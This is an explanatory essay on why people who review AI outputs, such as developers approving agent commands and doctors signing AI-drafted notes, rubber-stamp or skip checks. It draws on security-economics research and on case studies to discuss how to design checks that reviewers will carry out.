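# Why human reviewers of AI outputs skip or rubber-stamp checks, and how to design checks they will carry out

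## What human review of AI outputs asks of people

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced, or what it proposes to do, before it takes effect. For example, developers approve commands before a coding program runs them, doctors sign notes that software has drafted, and police officers confirm or change a computed risk level. Organisations rely on human review because AI systems make errors that nobody can list in advance, and in some fields the law requires it. A *review step* is a point in a process where this examination is required, and the *reviewer* is the person who carries it out, whether a specialist, an employee or an ordinary user of the system.

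Putting a person at that point does not guarantee that they check anything. Decades of computer security research have documented how people ignore, rush through or get round the checks that employers and software impose on them. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps and use other software to do so. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly complain that users of these agents constantly hear that they should double-check the results, but get almost nothing that would help them do it. Why reviewers skip a check depends a good deal on what it demands of them, so this section describes a few checks from the reviewer's point of view.

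### Three review steps

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on the developer's computer. In its manual mode, it stops before many commands and waits for the developer to answer a permission prompt. In the example in Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. "Yes" runs the command once. Another option runs it and saves a rule that lets commands beginning with `npm test` run without a prompt, both in this session and in later ones on the same project. "No" refuses the command, and the agent stops there unless the developer types a reason. The developer can also leave these decisions to an automated check, which is now the default on most paid plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

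The screen doesn't show the developer what `npm test` will do. The command runs whatever script the project lists under that name. It is nearly always harmless, but to be sure, the developer would have to open the file and read the script, which the agent may have edited a few minutes earlier.

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a clinical note. The doctor must compare the draft with what the patient said and what the examination showed, correct it, and submit it to the patient's record. If the doctor does nothing, the record has no note. Some errors are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch draft in which the stomach drug pantoprazole had become *plantenzorg*, "plant care". Other errors read well, as when a patient in the same paper described a history of cancer and the draft included advice to continue chemotherapy. The doctor who signs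 the draft is responsible for whatever it contains. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders went through notes from 200 consultations and found that clinicians mostly changed clinical facts (orders for tests and procedures, symptoms, prescriptions, diagnoses) and much less often the style.

In Spain, a police system called VioGén computes a risk score for women who report violence by a partner or former partner, and the protection they receive depends on that score. According to the German website reframetech, officers can raise the score by hand. To do that well, an officer has to notice something about the woman's situation that the score does not reflect. If the officer does nothing, the score stands, whereas inaction by the developer holds back the command.

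One of the two possible answers can also take more work than the other. The British Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action, and an official accepts or rejects each recommendation. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports, based on documents the organisation obtained through freedom of information requests, that officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance, and that they have longer to change a rejection. The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's information regulator, that it sets no targets for either answer and encourages staff to reject a recommendation where the action is not appropriate. Both accounts can be true, since an official with a backlog may be free to reject a recommendation but still has to write more to do so.

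### Skipping the check and missing the error

*Noncompliance* means not carrying out a review step as intended, and it takes several forms. *Rubber-stamping* is approving an output without examining it enough to find an error, like a doctor who signs a note after glancing at its first line. *Bypass* is switching off, pre-approving or avoiding a review step. A developer can bypass Claude Code's prompts with a saved rule, or with a setting that Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments where the agent can do no damage. A developer who uses the setting there is following the instructions. A *workaround* is a check that the reviewer devises and uses in place of the prescribed one.

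The idea of the workaround comes from security research. Kirlappos (2016), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, drew on 200 interviews and 2,129 survey responses from two large companies. Most employees who found the official security measures too disruptive to their work still cared about security. They made their own arrangements out of sight of the security department, which Kirlappos called "shadow security". He found that employees behaved insecurely when they did not know about the risk, when complying was too burdensome, or when the security mechanism made compliance impossible.

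Reviewers of AI outputs improvise in similar ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Several read the agent's plan and took it as an accurate account of what the agent then did. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, though wrong code can pass inadequate tests. One checked the names and inputs of the functions before submitting any code. That check would reveal a function that doesn't belong, but not a wrong calculation inside one that does, so whether it is a workaround or rubber-stamping depends on the error in question. The sample is small, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so the interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

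In an honest miss, by contrast, the reviewer looks carefully but still doesn't catch the error. One developer in the same study shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said. The feature worked, but the developer would have been poorly placed to spot a subtle fault. Omissions are hard even for experts to catch because, as *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, points out, the reader has to recognise what is absent. They also matter in practice. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026), emergency doctors in Melbourne made 872 additions to AI-drafted notes, and 722 of these concerned things already in the transcript of the consultation.

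A bad output with an approval on it looks the same whether the reviewer read it and missed the error or approved it without reading. *For the record* cites a result in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The remaining errors could have come both from doctors who read closely and from doctors who did not read. If the reviewer did not read, the check needs to take less effort or come less often. If the reviewer read and could not see the error, the remedy is better evidence, more knowledge of the subject, or a different reviewer.

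### Checking as a second job

Security researchers call the steps that achieve a user's goal the *primary task*. A *secondary task* is a step that the process requires but that the person does not experience as serving the goal. Kirlappos, who takes the distinction from Pfleeger and Sasse, gives the example of browser warnings about expired security certificates, which interrupt what the user is doing and are almost always false alarms. People have limited time and effort, so they neglect secondary tasks, sometimes by choice and sometimes through *habituation*, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus that involves no decision to ignore it.

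Review steps are usually secondary tasks in this sense. The emergency doctor's main job is to treat patients, and the developer's is to deliver a feature. Mitchell and colleagues stress that users of agents have to do the main task and the review at the same time. While pursuing their own goal, they are also supposed to grant permissions, judge the accuracy and safety of each step, and foresee what it might lead to.

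The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this can change with the circumstances. One developer, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because the job required knowing exactly how the code worked. Colleagues relied on that knowledge when they made decisions in meetings. Another developer, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "run wild".

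### Cheap to produce, costly to verify

All of this also applies to reviewing people's work, but AI reduces the effort of making something relative to the effort of checking it. A colleague spends hours writing a report, which limits how many reports a reviewer receives, but an AI system doesn't have that limit.

In the Melbourne study, the scribe drafted 248 notes at about 10 seconds each, or 41 minutes in all. Reading the 44,589 words of those drafts once, at an ordinary adult pace, would take 3.1 hours, and typing the corrections another 6.5. These times are modelled, not measured. By the same model, typing all the notes by hand would have taken 17.4 hours, so a doctor who read and corrected every draft would still have saved about seven hours.

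That result suggests that the Melbourne doctors could, in principle, have saved some time and still exercised real judgement over the notes. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, is more pessimistic. It accepts that a person can sensibly oversee a narrow tool that returns a single score, because the person only has to ask whether the score fits the wider situation. With general-purpose AI, which takes over the analysis itself, the paper calls it incoherent to expect both time savings and real human judgement over the same work. The potential time saving in Melbourne was small, though. *For the record* reports a simulation in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft. At that pace the 248 notes would have taken 18.6 hours, longer than typing them from scratch (the simulated notes may well have been longer or harder).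 Whatever the true figure, a doctor who signs without reading saves more time than one who reads.

Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they read their own code much faster than anyone else's, and that each time they asked the agent for a fix, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts too. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that software has the advantage that a program can test it and errors surface quickly. In law, by contrast, verification takes a qualified practitioner. Where only an expert can check, the number of experts limits how fast review can go, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) concludes that review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what the reviewers can handle.

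### What an approval rate can and cannot show

An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are reading the outputs will probably look first at the *approval rate*, the share of reviewed items that they approve. Suppose a system sends a reviewer 1,000 outputs, of which 30 are bad. The *base rate*, the share of items that are bad before review, is 3%. The *catch rate* is the share of bad items that the reviewer stops. A *false alarm* is a harmless item that a person or system flags, blocks or sends for review as if it were dangerous, which here means a good output that the reviewer rejects.

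A perfect reviewer rejects the 30 bad outputs and approves the other 970, an approval rate of 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30 outputs at random has the same approval rate. But on average only 0.9 of those 30 rejections are of bad outputs, so this reviewer approves about 29 of the 30 bad ones.

| Reviewer | Bad outputs rejected | False alarms | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
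| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Finds half the bad outputs | 15 | 15 | 97% | 50% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 0.9 on average | 29.1 on average | 97% | 3% |

If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, the approval rate is 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*. The approval rate alone is not enough to calculate both *c* and *f*. At a base rate of 3%, an approval rate of 97% is compatible with any catch rate from 0% to 100%.

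When the base rate of bad outputs is known, the approval rate does limit how many of them a reviewer can have caught. A reviewer who approves 99% of these 1,000 outputs has rejected ten, so can have caught at most ten of the 30 bad ones. Outside of tests, however, the base rate is usually unknown.

Careful reviewers can also produce the high approval rates that people quote as evidence of rubber-stamping. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that Spanish officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases (a figure that reframetech traces to a 2014 study) and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm. That may be right, but officers who thought hard about every case and found the score reasonable in 19 out of 20 would produce the same figure. The same caution applies to Anthropic's count that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission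 prompts.

Correction rates are also hard to interpret. In a survey for *Ambient AI in primary care*, 41% of 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes said they correct nearly all their documents, and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. The 16% may have simpler patients and better drafts, or they may read less. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight either, and asks organisations to look at review times and individual cases as well. Mitchell and colleagues worry about a possible feedback loop in training, though they have not measured it. If developers treat approvals as evidence that an agent did well, tired reviewers could end up rewarding output that is easy to approve.

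### How a check fails

A bad output can get past a reviewer for different reasons. The reviewer may decide that the check is not worth the effort, as the developer with the throwaway prototype did, or may be willing to check but too tired after the day's other checks. After enough identical prompts, the reviewer may stop noticing them and press the key before reading the command. Sometimes the reviewer reads every line and still cannot see the error, because the draft leaves out something the patient said.

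## When skipping a check is a reasonable choice

A developer who approves a command without opening the script behind it may have a better use for the five minutes it would take to check. Herley (2009) made a similar case about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, arguing that users who ignored advice about passwords and suspicious websites were mostly right, because following it would have taken more effort than it saved. Other security researchers have blamed lazy users or advice that was too hard to follow.

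### Herley's argument about security advice

Security advice takes a little effort every day from everyone who follows it, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, imagines an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes per person per year, or about 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day uses more of people's time than the attack does, even if it stops every attack.

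If a piece of security advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp, and each victim suffers harm H, the advice is worth following only if the effort is a smaller burden than the expected harm it prevents, Δp × H. Herley complains that people who write security advice ask only whether Δp is above zero, which gives the user's time no value. They also tend to describe the worst case, which is 1/p times as bad as the average user's outcome if a fraction p of users fall victim each year.

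He applied this to the advice to read web addresses carefully. In phishing, a fake website collects the passwords of people who take it for the real one. Users learned to look for misspellings such as "paypa1", so attackers put the correct name in the wrong part of the address, and the advice had to expand to explain how addresses work. Phishing caught about 0.37% of users a year. If each victim lost ten hours, that averages 2.22 minutes per user per year. Reading addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents per internet user. Users mostly didn't bear even that loss, because banks generally refunded victims and federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days.

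Certificate warnings, which browsers show when they cannot confirm a website's identity, did even worse. Herley found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites generally set off no warnings because they rarely used certificates. The warnings people saw came almost entirely from legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates, so he concluded that approximately 100% of them were false alarms. This conclusion applies to the web of 2009 and rests on a failure to find counterexamples, since nobody had measured how often the attacks occurred.

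Herley did not call the advice useless. A strong password is better than a weak one, and he ends his paper by noting that it should not encourage anyone to ignore security policies. He also thought that each new demand competes with all the earlier ones for the same limited effort, but his basic calculation applies to one demand at a time.

### A rule for a single check

The same sum applies to a review step. A check pays when

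base rate × chance that a careful look catches the error × harm avoided > cost of looking,

or *bcH* > *k*, where *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate, *H* the harm avoided and *k* the cost of looking. The harm avoided is what an error would do if it got through, minus the cost of repairing it now. If automated tests would catch the error anyway, the reviewer adds nothing by catching it too, so *c* should include only errors that nothing else would stop. The cost includes the reviewer's time and any good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

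Suppose that 1% of outputs are bad, that a careful check catches 70% of the bad ones, and that each check takes five minutes and costs $5. Then 0.7% of checks, or about one in 143, stop an error, so the organisation spends about $714 on reviewing for each error it stops. The check is worth doing if an average error causes more than $714 of harm.

| Harm from one missed error | Value of one check | Does it cover the $5? |
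|---|---|---|
| $5,000 to the organisation | $35 | Yes |
| $20 of that $5,000 to the reviewer | $0.14 | No |
| $200 to everyone together | $1.40 | No |

The first two rows have the same output and the same error, but the organisation gains $30 from each check after paying for it, while a reviewer who values those five minutes at $5 would lose $4.86 by doing it. In the last row, the combined harm to the reviewer, the organisation and everyone else is too small to justify a five-minute check, so nobody has a reason to want it.

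Herley's calculation also applies to AI outputs, but his conclusion about certificate warnings doesn't automatically follow. Almost none of those warnings involved a real attack, whereas the AI scribe in Melbourne often left things out of its drafts, though many of the omissions may have been minor. Herley's users were also using their own time, while checking is often part of a reviewer's job. Skipping a five-minute check can therefore be a sensible use of time and still be a breach of duty.

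### A wasteful check, or the wrong person paying

The table shows two reasons for skipping a check, which look identical in a log of approvals. If an error costs everyone together $200, reviewers who skip the check are saving their organisation money. Training them to comply would lose $3.60 per output, so the organisation should drop the check, make it cheaper or keep it for riskier outputs. If an error costs the organisation $5,000, the check is worthwhile for the organisation, but the reviewer makes the effort and gets almost none of the benefit. The organisation should keep that check, and it has to change what the reviewer gains or loses by doing it.

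Whether a check is wasteful can also depend on the item. *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?* (Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson, 2018) works through a hypothetical case in which Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, offers its workers two-factor authentication, which requires a code from their phone at each login. Under the risks the researchers assumed, there would be a net loss of $126 per 1,000 workers if everyone used it, but a gain of $96 if only those with enough money at stake or a high enough risk did. The researchers stress that the precise amounts mean little, but the example shows how a precaution can be worth having for some people but not others.

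In 2023, ProPublica reported on a review step at Cigna, an American health insurer, whose errors affected people outside the company. An algorithm flagged claims for tests that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected over 300,000 claims through this system in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work; five minutes per claim would have taken about 25,000 hours. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings.

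The former executives who spoke to ProPublica described a calculation much like the one above. Having a nurse and a doctor review a claim before rejecting it could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims themselves. Cigna had therefore been paying for some tests without reviewing the claims, and it bore the cost of any mistakes. Once a test was on the list, Cigna instead rejected mismatched claims without review. A careful check may have been too expensive for Cigna under both arrangements, but under the second, patients paid for any mistake unless they appealed. Cigna expected 5% of them to do so. One patient, himself a doctor, fought over a $350 blood test until an outside reviewer found in his favour, seven months after the test.

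*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. A worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result, and the worker and the institution have separate gains and losses. Although nobody in the model is biased or misinformed, some workers who are poor at spotting errors hand over the task and check little or nothing, even when the institution would be better off if they did the work by hand. A small change in ability can abruptly switch a worker from one way of working to another. A better AI system can leave the institution worse off, because more of these workers then find it worthwhile to delegate.

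For illustration, the model was fitted to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 findings in 44.7% of cases. With the AI system's output, the figure fell to 39.5%, and each case took about a third less time. The difference in accuracy is only two cases, too few to be evidence that the model is right.

### Deadlines, targets, blame and liability

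People check AI outputs more carefully when a correct answer is worth more to them and when checking takes less effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. In one, 114 participants were offered a bonus of either $0.01 or $0.50 per correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. In another, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the system drew its route on the maze than when it listed the turns in writing, which took more effort to follow. The tasks were puzzles and the sums were small, but the results are hard to explain if people accept whatever a computer suggests regardless of the stakes.

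A reviewer's time is more valuable near a deadline. Five minutes may be worth $5 on an ordinary afternoon and far more just before a release, when a whole team is waiting. Output targets also discourage careful checks, because each one leaves less time for the items that count towards the target. At Cigna, doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared. Extra paperwork for rejections, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool, makes acting on an error more work.

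Blame makes a check more worthwhile to the reviewer by increasing the harm they suffer from a missed error. The $20 in the example could represent a 2% chance that someone traces the error back to the reviewer, leading to a reprimand they would pay $1,000 to avoid. For the check to be worth $5 to the reviewer, the expected blame would have to rise from $20 to $714 per missed error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly says that shallow code review becomes "the rational response" when the expected consequence of a missed defect feels remote.

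Blame gives reviewers a reason to look only if it depends on whether they looked. A reviewer who expects the same reprimand for missing an error after looking as for approving without looking may as well skip the five-minute check. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of responsibility in human oversight, warns that an overseer with very little control over a system can become a scapegoat when something goes wrong. The overseer's signature may then protect the organisation without making anyone look more carefully. Blame for delays discourages checking, and it is often more certain than blame for a missed error, because everyone can see who is holding up a release.

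Liability determines who bears the loss from a missed error, and so how much reason a person has to check. Bank customers had little reason to study web addresses when the bank would refund their losses. A doctor who is responsible for everything in a signed note has much more reason to read it, provided that errors are discovered and traced to the doctor.

An organisation could also pay reviewers for being right, but this gets expensive as AI systems improve. In the example, a careful look raises the chance of a correct final output from 99% to 99.7%. If the reviewer earns a fixed sum for each correct output, that sum must be $714 for the extra 0.7 percentage points to be worth $5 of effort. If one output in 1,000 is bad instead of one in 100, it must be $7,143. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under payments of this kind the amount needed grows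 at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI system's error rate. Under any scheme that bases pay only on observed accuracy, however elaborate, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort rises without limit as errors become rarer.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, had described a version of this as the human-AI contracting paradox. A summary of their work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, lists three options for a rational manager: put off adopting the better system, use it without oversight and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors with known answers and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting them. The reviewer's reward then depends on how many errors the organisation plants, even if the AI system makes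 few of its own. All of this assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Most of the employees in Kirlappos's security research cared about security, and a reviewer who takes pride in the work needs a smaller bonus, or none.

Poorly targeted bonuses can also change behaviour without improving the result. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) consider a person who can accept an AI system's answer or work out their own. If avoiding the effort is worth $1 to them and a right answer is worth $10 more than a wrong one, a rational person accepts the AI's answer unless their own chance of being right is more than ten percentage points higher than the AI's. Someone who would be right 78% of the time therefore defers to a system that is right 70% of the time.

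In an experiment, 180 people classified distorted images under time pressure, with an AI system's suggestion on each. Without a bonus for independent work, participants accepted the suggestion outright 50.5% of the time. When every correct independent answer earned a bonus, this fell to 13.0%, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. Some participants admitted choosing to "solve" an image only to collect the bonus and then giving the AI's answer. When the bonus applied only to images on which the AI system was unsure, people accepted 19.9% of suggestions outright and accuracy rose to 65.3%. The gain was larger, from 49.9% to 57.3%, on images where people tend to do better than the AI.

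### Rare catastrophes

Herley's examples involve losses that are small and mostly recoverable, but the same reasoning does not excuse skipping a check against disaster. Suppose one output in 100,000 would cause $100 million of harm and, as before, a careful look catches 70% of such errors. Each check is then worth $700, far more than its $5 cost. An organisation that such a loss would bankrupt should be willing to pay even more, because it could not make up the loss over later years.

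A check can be worth less to the reviewer than to the organisation, because the reviewer has less to lose. If the worst outcome for them is losing a job and savings worth $100,000, the same check is worth 70 cents to them. Bankruptcy also limits the organisation's losses, so when a disaster would mostly hurt outsiders, both may check too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes a version of this problem in an economic model where firms pay for verification to keep their AI agents on useful work. In that model, when the agents also add to a risk that all firms share, moving some spending from AI capacity to verification leaves society better off, though owners do not always buy too little verification.

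Herley's complaint about worst cases still applies. Anyone can justify any check by imagining a large enough disaster, and if every prompt comes with that justification, the reviewer can't tell which ones matter. And if the reviewer couldn't recognise the dangerous output, the check is worth nothing however large the potential harm, and the organisation needs some other protection.

Herley thought it might be impossible to design worthwhile advice for the whole population about very rare attacks, and suggested aiming it at the people most at risk. Reviewers can likewise check only the outputs that could do serious damage. If all the dangerous commands are among the 1% that can delete customer data, reviewing only those gives the same protection as reviewing every command, with a hundredth of the effort.

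### When nobody knows the error rate

The rule requires a base rate for bad outputs, and usually nobody has one. Herley had the same difficulty with passwords because he found no data on how often most attacks succeeded. Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. With $200 at stake in the example, the check is worth doing only if more than 3.6% of outputs are bad, and an organisation may be confident that the true figure is lower. With $5,000 at stake, the threshold is one in 700, and reviewers can't tell from everyday experience whether the AI system's error rate is above or below that. Even if 1% of outputs were bad, more than a third of reviewers would see none in their first 100.

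*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how many drafts someone must audit to show that errors are rare enough to skip checking. In its example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an existing error, fixing it takes ten minutes, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking saves time on average if more than 0.85% of drafts are bad. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that, someone has to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. For the one-in-700 threshold, the number is about 2,100, and the auditors must not miss anything. Reviewers who stop checking because the outputs have "always been fine" have rarely done an audit like this.

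Checks also produce the information needed to decide whether to go on checking, a benefit the rule leaves out. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) argues that as AI agents make fewer errors, users will check less to catch errors and more to keep their trust in line with the agent's actual reliability. That is a good reason to keep some checks even when the errors they catch don't justify the effort, but not to check everything, because a careful audit of a random sample measures the error rate better than a hurried look at every output.

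### Reviewers who misjudge the risk

A reviewer can also misjudge whether a check is worth the time because they have the AI system's error rate wrong. In Lijo's model, someone who believes the system makes a tenth as many errors as it really does saves about 12 minutes per task on checking and repairs, but the extra errors that get through take up more time than that. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per task, often of someone else's time. Believing that errors are ten times as common as they are wastes only about seven minutes. Lijo tested part of this on short financial briefs, with an AI model rather than a person as the reviewer. When the drafter's error rate was understated tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none.

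Redmiles and colleagues gave 125 online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told the workers the exact chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account and how much protection two-factor authentication would give, then let them choose whether to use it. Choosing at random would produce the better choice 50% of the time. Based on the researchers' estimate of what the workers' time was worth, 48% made the better choice. When 107 of them played again under newly assigned conditions, 58% did.

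This fits poorly with the strong version of Herley's claim, in which users understand the risks better than experts do. Laziness doesn't fully explain the participants' mistakes, because when the risk was lowest and the extra login step was never worth the time, only a third of them declined it in the first round. Participants were also more likely to take the protection when the stated risk was higher or the protection was stronger. A defender of Herley can reply that the argument requires only that people in general give up on precautions that bring them little, not that each user calculates correctly. A high rate of skipping a review step is therefore a reason to investigate whether the check is worthwhile, but not proof that it isn't.

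People's behaviour in the first round was the best predictor of their behaviour in the second, even though their risks had changed. This may partly reflect stable preferences, since someone who finds the extra step annoying one week will probably find it annoying the next. But a reviewer who got into the habit of skipping checks when the stakes were low may keep approving outputs unread after the organisation starts using the system for something important.

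## The compliance budget: how required effort adds up

Herley's calculation deals with one check at a time. But a developer who approves a command unread may already have answered forty prompts, changed a password and taken a security course that day. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) proposed that employees will put up with only a limited total of such effort. They called this total the *compliance budget* and advised companies to manage it like a financial budget, because it can limit what security measures achieve.

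### What employees weigh

The three researchers asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't comply with security policies. The reasons employees gave were the drawbacks and benefits they had experienced or expected for themselves, and those they expected for the company.

*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of lecture slides by Sasse, lists what employees consider when deciding whether to follow a security rule. Complying takes physical and mental work, and it can delay the employee's main task, make it fail or force the employee to start again. Breaking the rule risks punishment for the employee and a loss of money or reputation for the company. Employees weigh these risks by how likely they seem.

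Kirlappos adds some social drawbacks from earlier research by Weirich. An employee who refuses to share a password may lose a colleague's trust, or look paranoid. A reviewer who sends back the same colleague's AI-drafted report for the third time can expect similar reactions.

According to Sasse, the burden people perceive affects their decision whether to comply more than the burden an observer could measure. Two minutes on a form that nobody seems to read may therefore discourage reviewers more than ten minutes on a check that found a mistake last week.

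The perceived burdens also add up across tasks. Sasse's examples include spending 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. Someone who did both would lose about 134 hours in a year of 220 working days, which is more than three working weeks.

A budget adds a second condition to the rule for a single check. Suppose a reviewer faces *n* required checks in a day, with perceived costs *k*₁, *k*₂ and so on up to *k*ₙ, and will bear no more than *B* in total. The reviewer will carry out all of them only if

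*k*₁ + *k*₂ + … + *k*ₙ ≤ *B*.

A list of checks can be too long even when each check is worthwhile by itself. One plausible reason is that the first ten minutes of checking use slack time, while the next hour takes time from work with a deadline. This also means that *B* changes from day to day. Kirlappos notes that people will put up with less when they are under pressure to deliver, and gives the example of an employee who urgently needs information and uses a personal computer to bypass the company's website filter.

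### Past the threshold

Beautement and colleagues found that people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance declines. Employees who reach that point may still follow some rules, and some reorganise their work to avoid the most annoying mechanisms. Sasse's slides list longer-term effects that security logs would not record as violations: employees stop answering email from home, leave the company laptop at the office, give up working with outside organisations, or resign.

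Managers can respond by reducing the effort a rule takes. In interviews that Kirlappos, Simon Parkin and Sasse published in 2014, 19 of 118 employees said they behaved securely because it took very little extra work or came with something they had to do anyway. One was about to move to an office with shared desks, where nobody would leave papers out overnight because they wouldn't know where they were sitting the next day.

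Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse warn that frustration with burdensome rules discourages people from following easy ones too, because "it all adds up". Awareness campaigns don't help much if the mechanisms remain burdensome, since employees see the campaign as more wasted time. Kirlappos also writes that much security training has nothing to do with the employee's own job, so employees use up their limited effort working out which parts apply to them. A company that responds to rubber-stamping with a compulsory course may therefore use up effort that it wants people to put into reviewing.

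The third option is to drop requirements that achieve little, so that employees have more effort left for the important ones. That requires knowing what the company already asks of people. Shostack + Friends Blog's *SHB Session 4* (2009), a set of notes on a talk by Sasse, records her advice to write down everything users need to do and know. Bentham's Gaze's *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post on a blog by security researchers at University College London, suggests documenting employees' "security diet", meaning where their time for security goes. The post adds that companies often require training without providing time for it, so employees have to find the hours themselves and justify them to managers who are waiting for other work. It recommends that the security team negotiate paid time for training instead. A company could do the same for reviewing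 AI outputs, which would increase the compliance budget itself.

### When rules conflict with work

Larger studies followed the original 17 interviews. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *“Comply or Die” Is Dead*, drew on 126 interviews at a large energy company and a survey with 1,256 responses. They concluded that employees failed to comply mainly because they saw security as conflicting with productive work.

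Half of the employees shared passwords when a colleague needed access to a system, because getting the permissions changed "would take ages". Some managers considered this acceptable. And 53% had used their own unencrypted USB drives for data they thought was sensitive, because the company's encrypted drives were slower and harder to use. The researchers analysed all 126 interviews for access control but only some for other subjects, so the USB figure may come from fewer people.

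For the survey, the researchers turned conflicts from the interviews into short scenarios. Each scenario offered four responses, all against the rules. Employees ranked the responses by how likely they were to choose them and rated how serious each breach would be. In one scenario, a group has to share a large set of files before a deadline, but some members don't have permission to open them, and getting it takes about a week. The most popular choice, at 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to everyone on the group's mailing list. The people who chose this rated its severity four out of five. In their comments, most respondents described the consequences of missing the deadline as definite and severe, and the security risk as only a possibility.

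These employees knew their choice was risky, so teaching them about the risk would probably have changed little. But every option available to them was a violation, so the 32.6% shows which violation people prefer, not how often they break rules.

Threats of punishment don't remove the conflict either. One of the three researchers had studied a company that publicly threatened to dismiss anyone who broke one of its main security rules. Carrying out the threat would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month.

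In *Productive Security*, Beautement, Becker and colleagues (2016) developed the scenario survey into a method for studying large numbers of employees. They based the questions on interviews and found important differences between groups of staff at a large multinational company, which then used the work when setting its policies.

*Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Becker, Parkin and Sasse, 2017) classified 608 responses from this survey by people's attitude to security policy and by whom or what they relied on to solve the problem. The researchers' own summary, *Find Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (Bentham's Gaze, 2017), gives figures for separate parts of the company. In sales and service, about 63% relied on existing systems and rules, compared with 40% across the company. In operations, 55% of the employees with the most active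 attitude to security nevertheless gave answers typical of people who think their own actions make little difference.

A manager therefore shouldn't expect the same check to get the same response everywhere in a company. But the survey recorded attitudes and choices, not how much effort people had already made, so it can't show whether some divisions have larger compliance budgets than others. Some respondents also objected to the choices on offer. One, asked about sending data over an insecure connection, wanted the option to report the problem and wait for a fix, even though the work was crucial.

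### Shadow security

The 118 interviews from 2014 seem to be largely the same ones that Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse had used a year earlier. This time the researchers concentrated on what employees did after deciding they couldn't follow a rule. All 118 employees knew the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Even so, 47 described situations in which following the prescribed procedure would slow their work, and 53 said security mechanisms had blocked it altogether.

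Many of their solutions kept some of the protection. For example, 37 employees wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used and then took steps to protect the list. One copied files to an unencrypted USB drive and deleted them after the transfer. This employee had thought about losing the drive but perhaps didn't know that other people can often recover deleted files. "Shadow security" therefore reduces the risks employees understand and may leave the others untouched.

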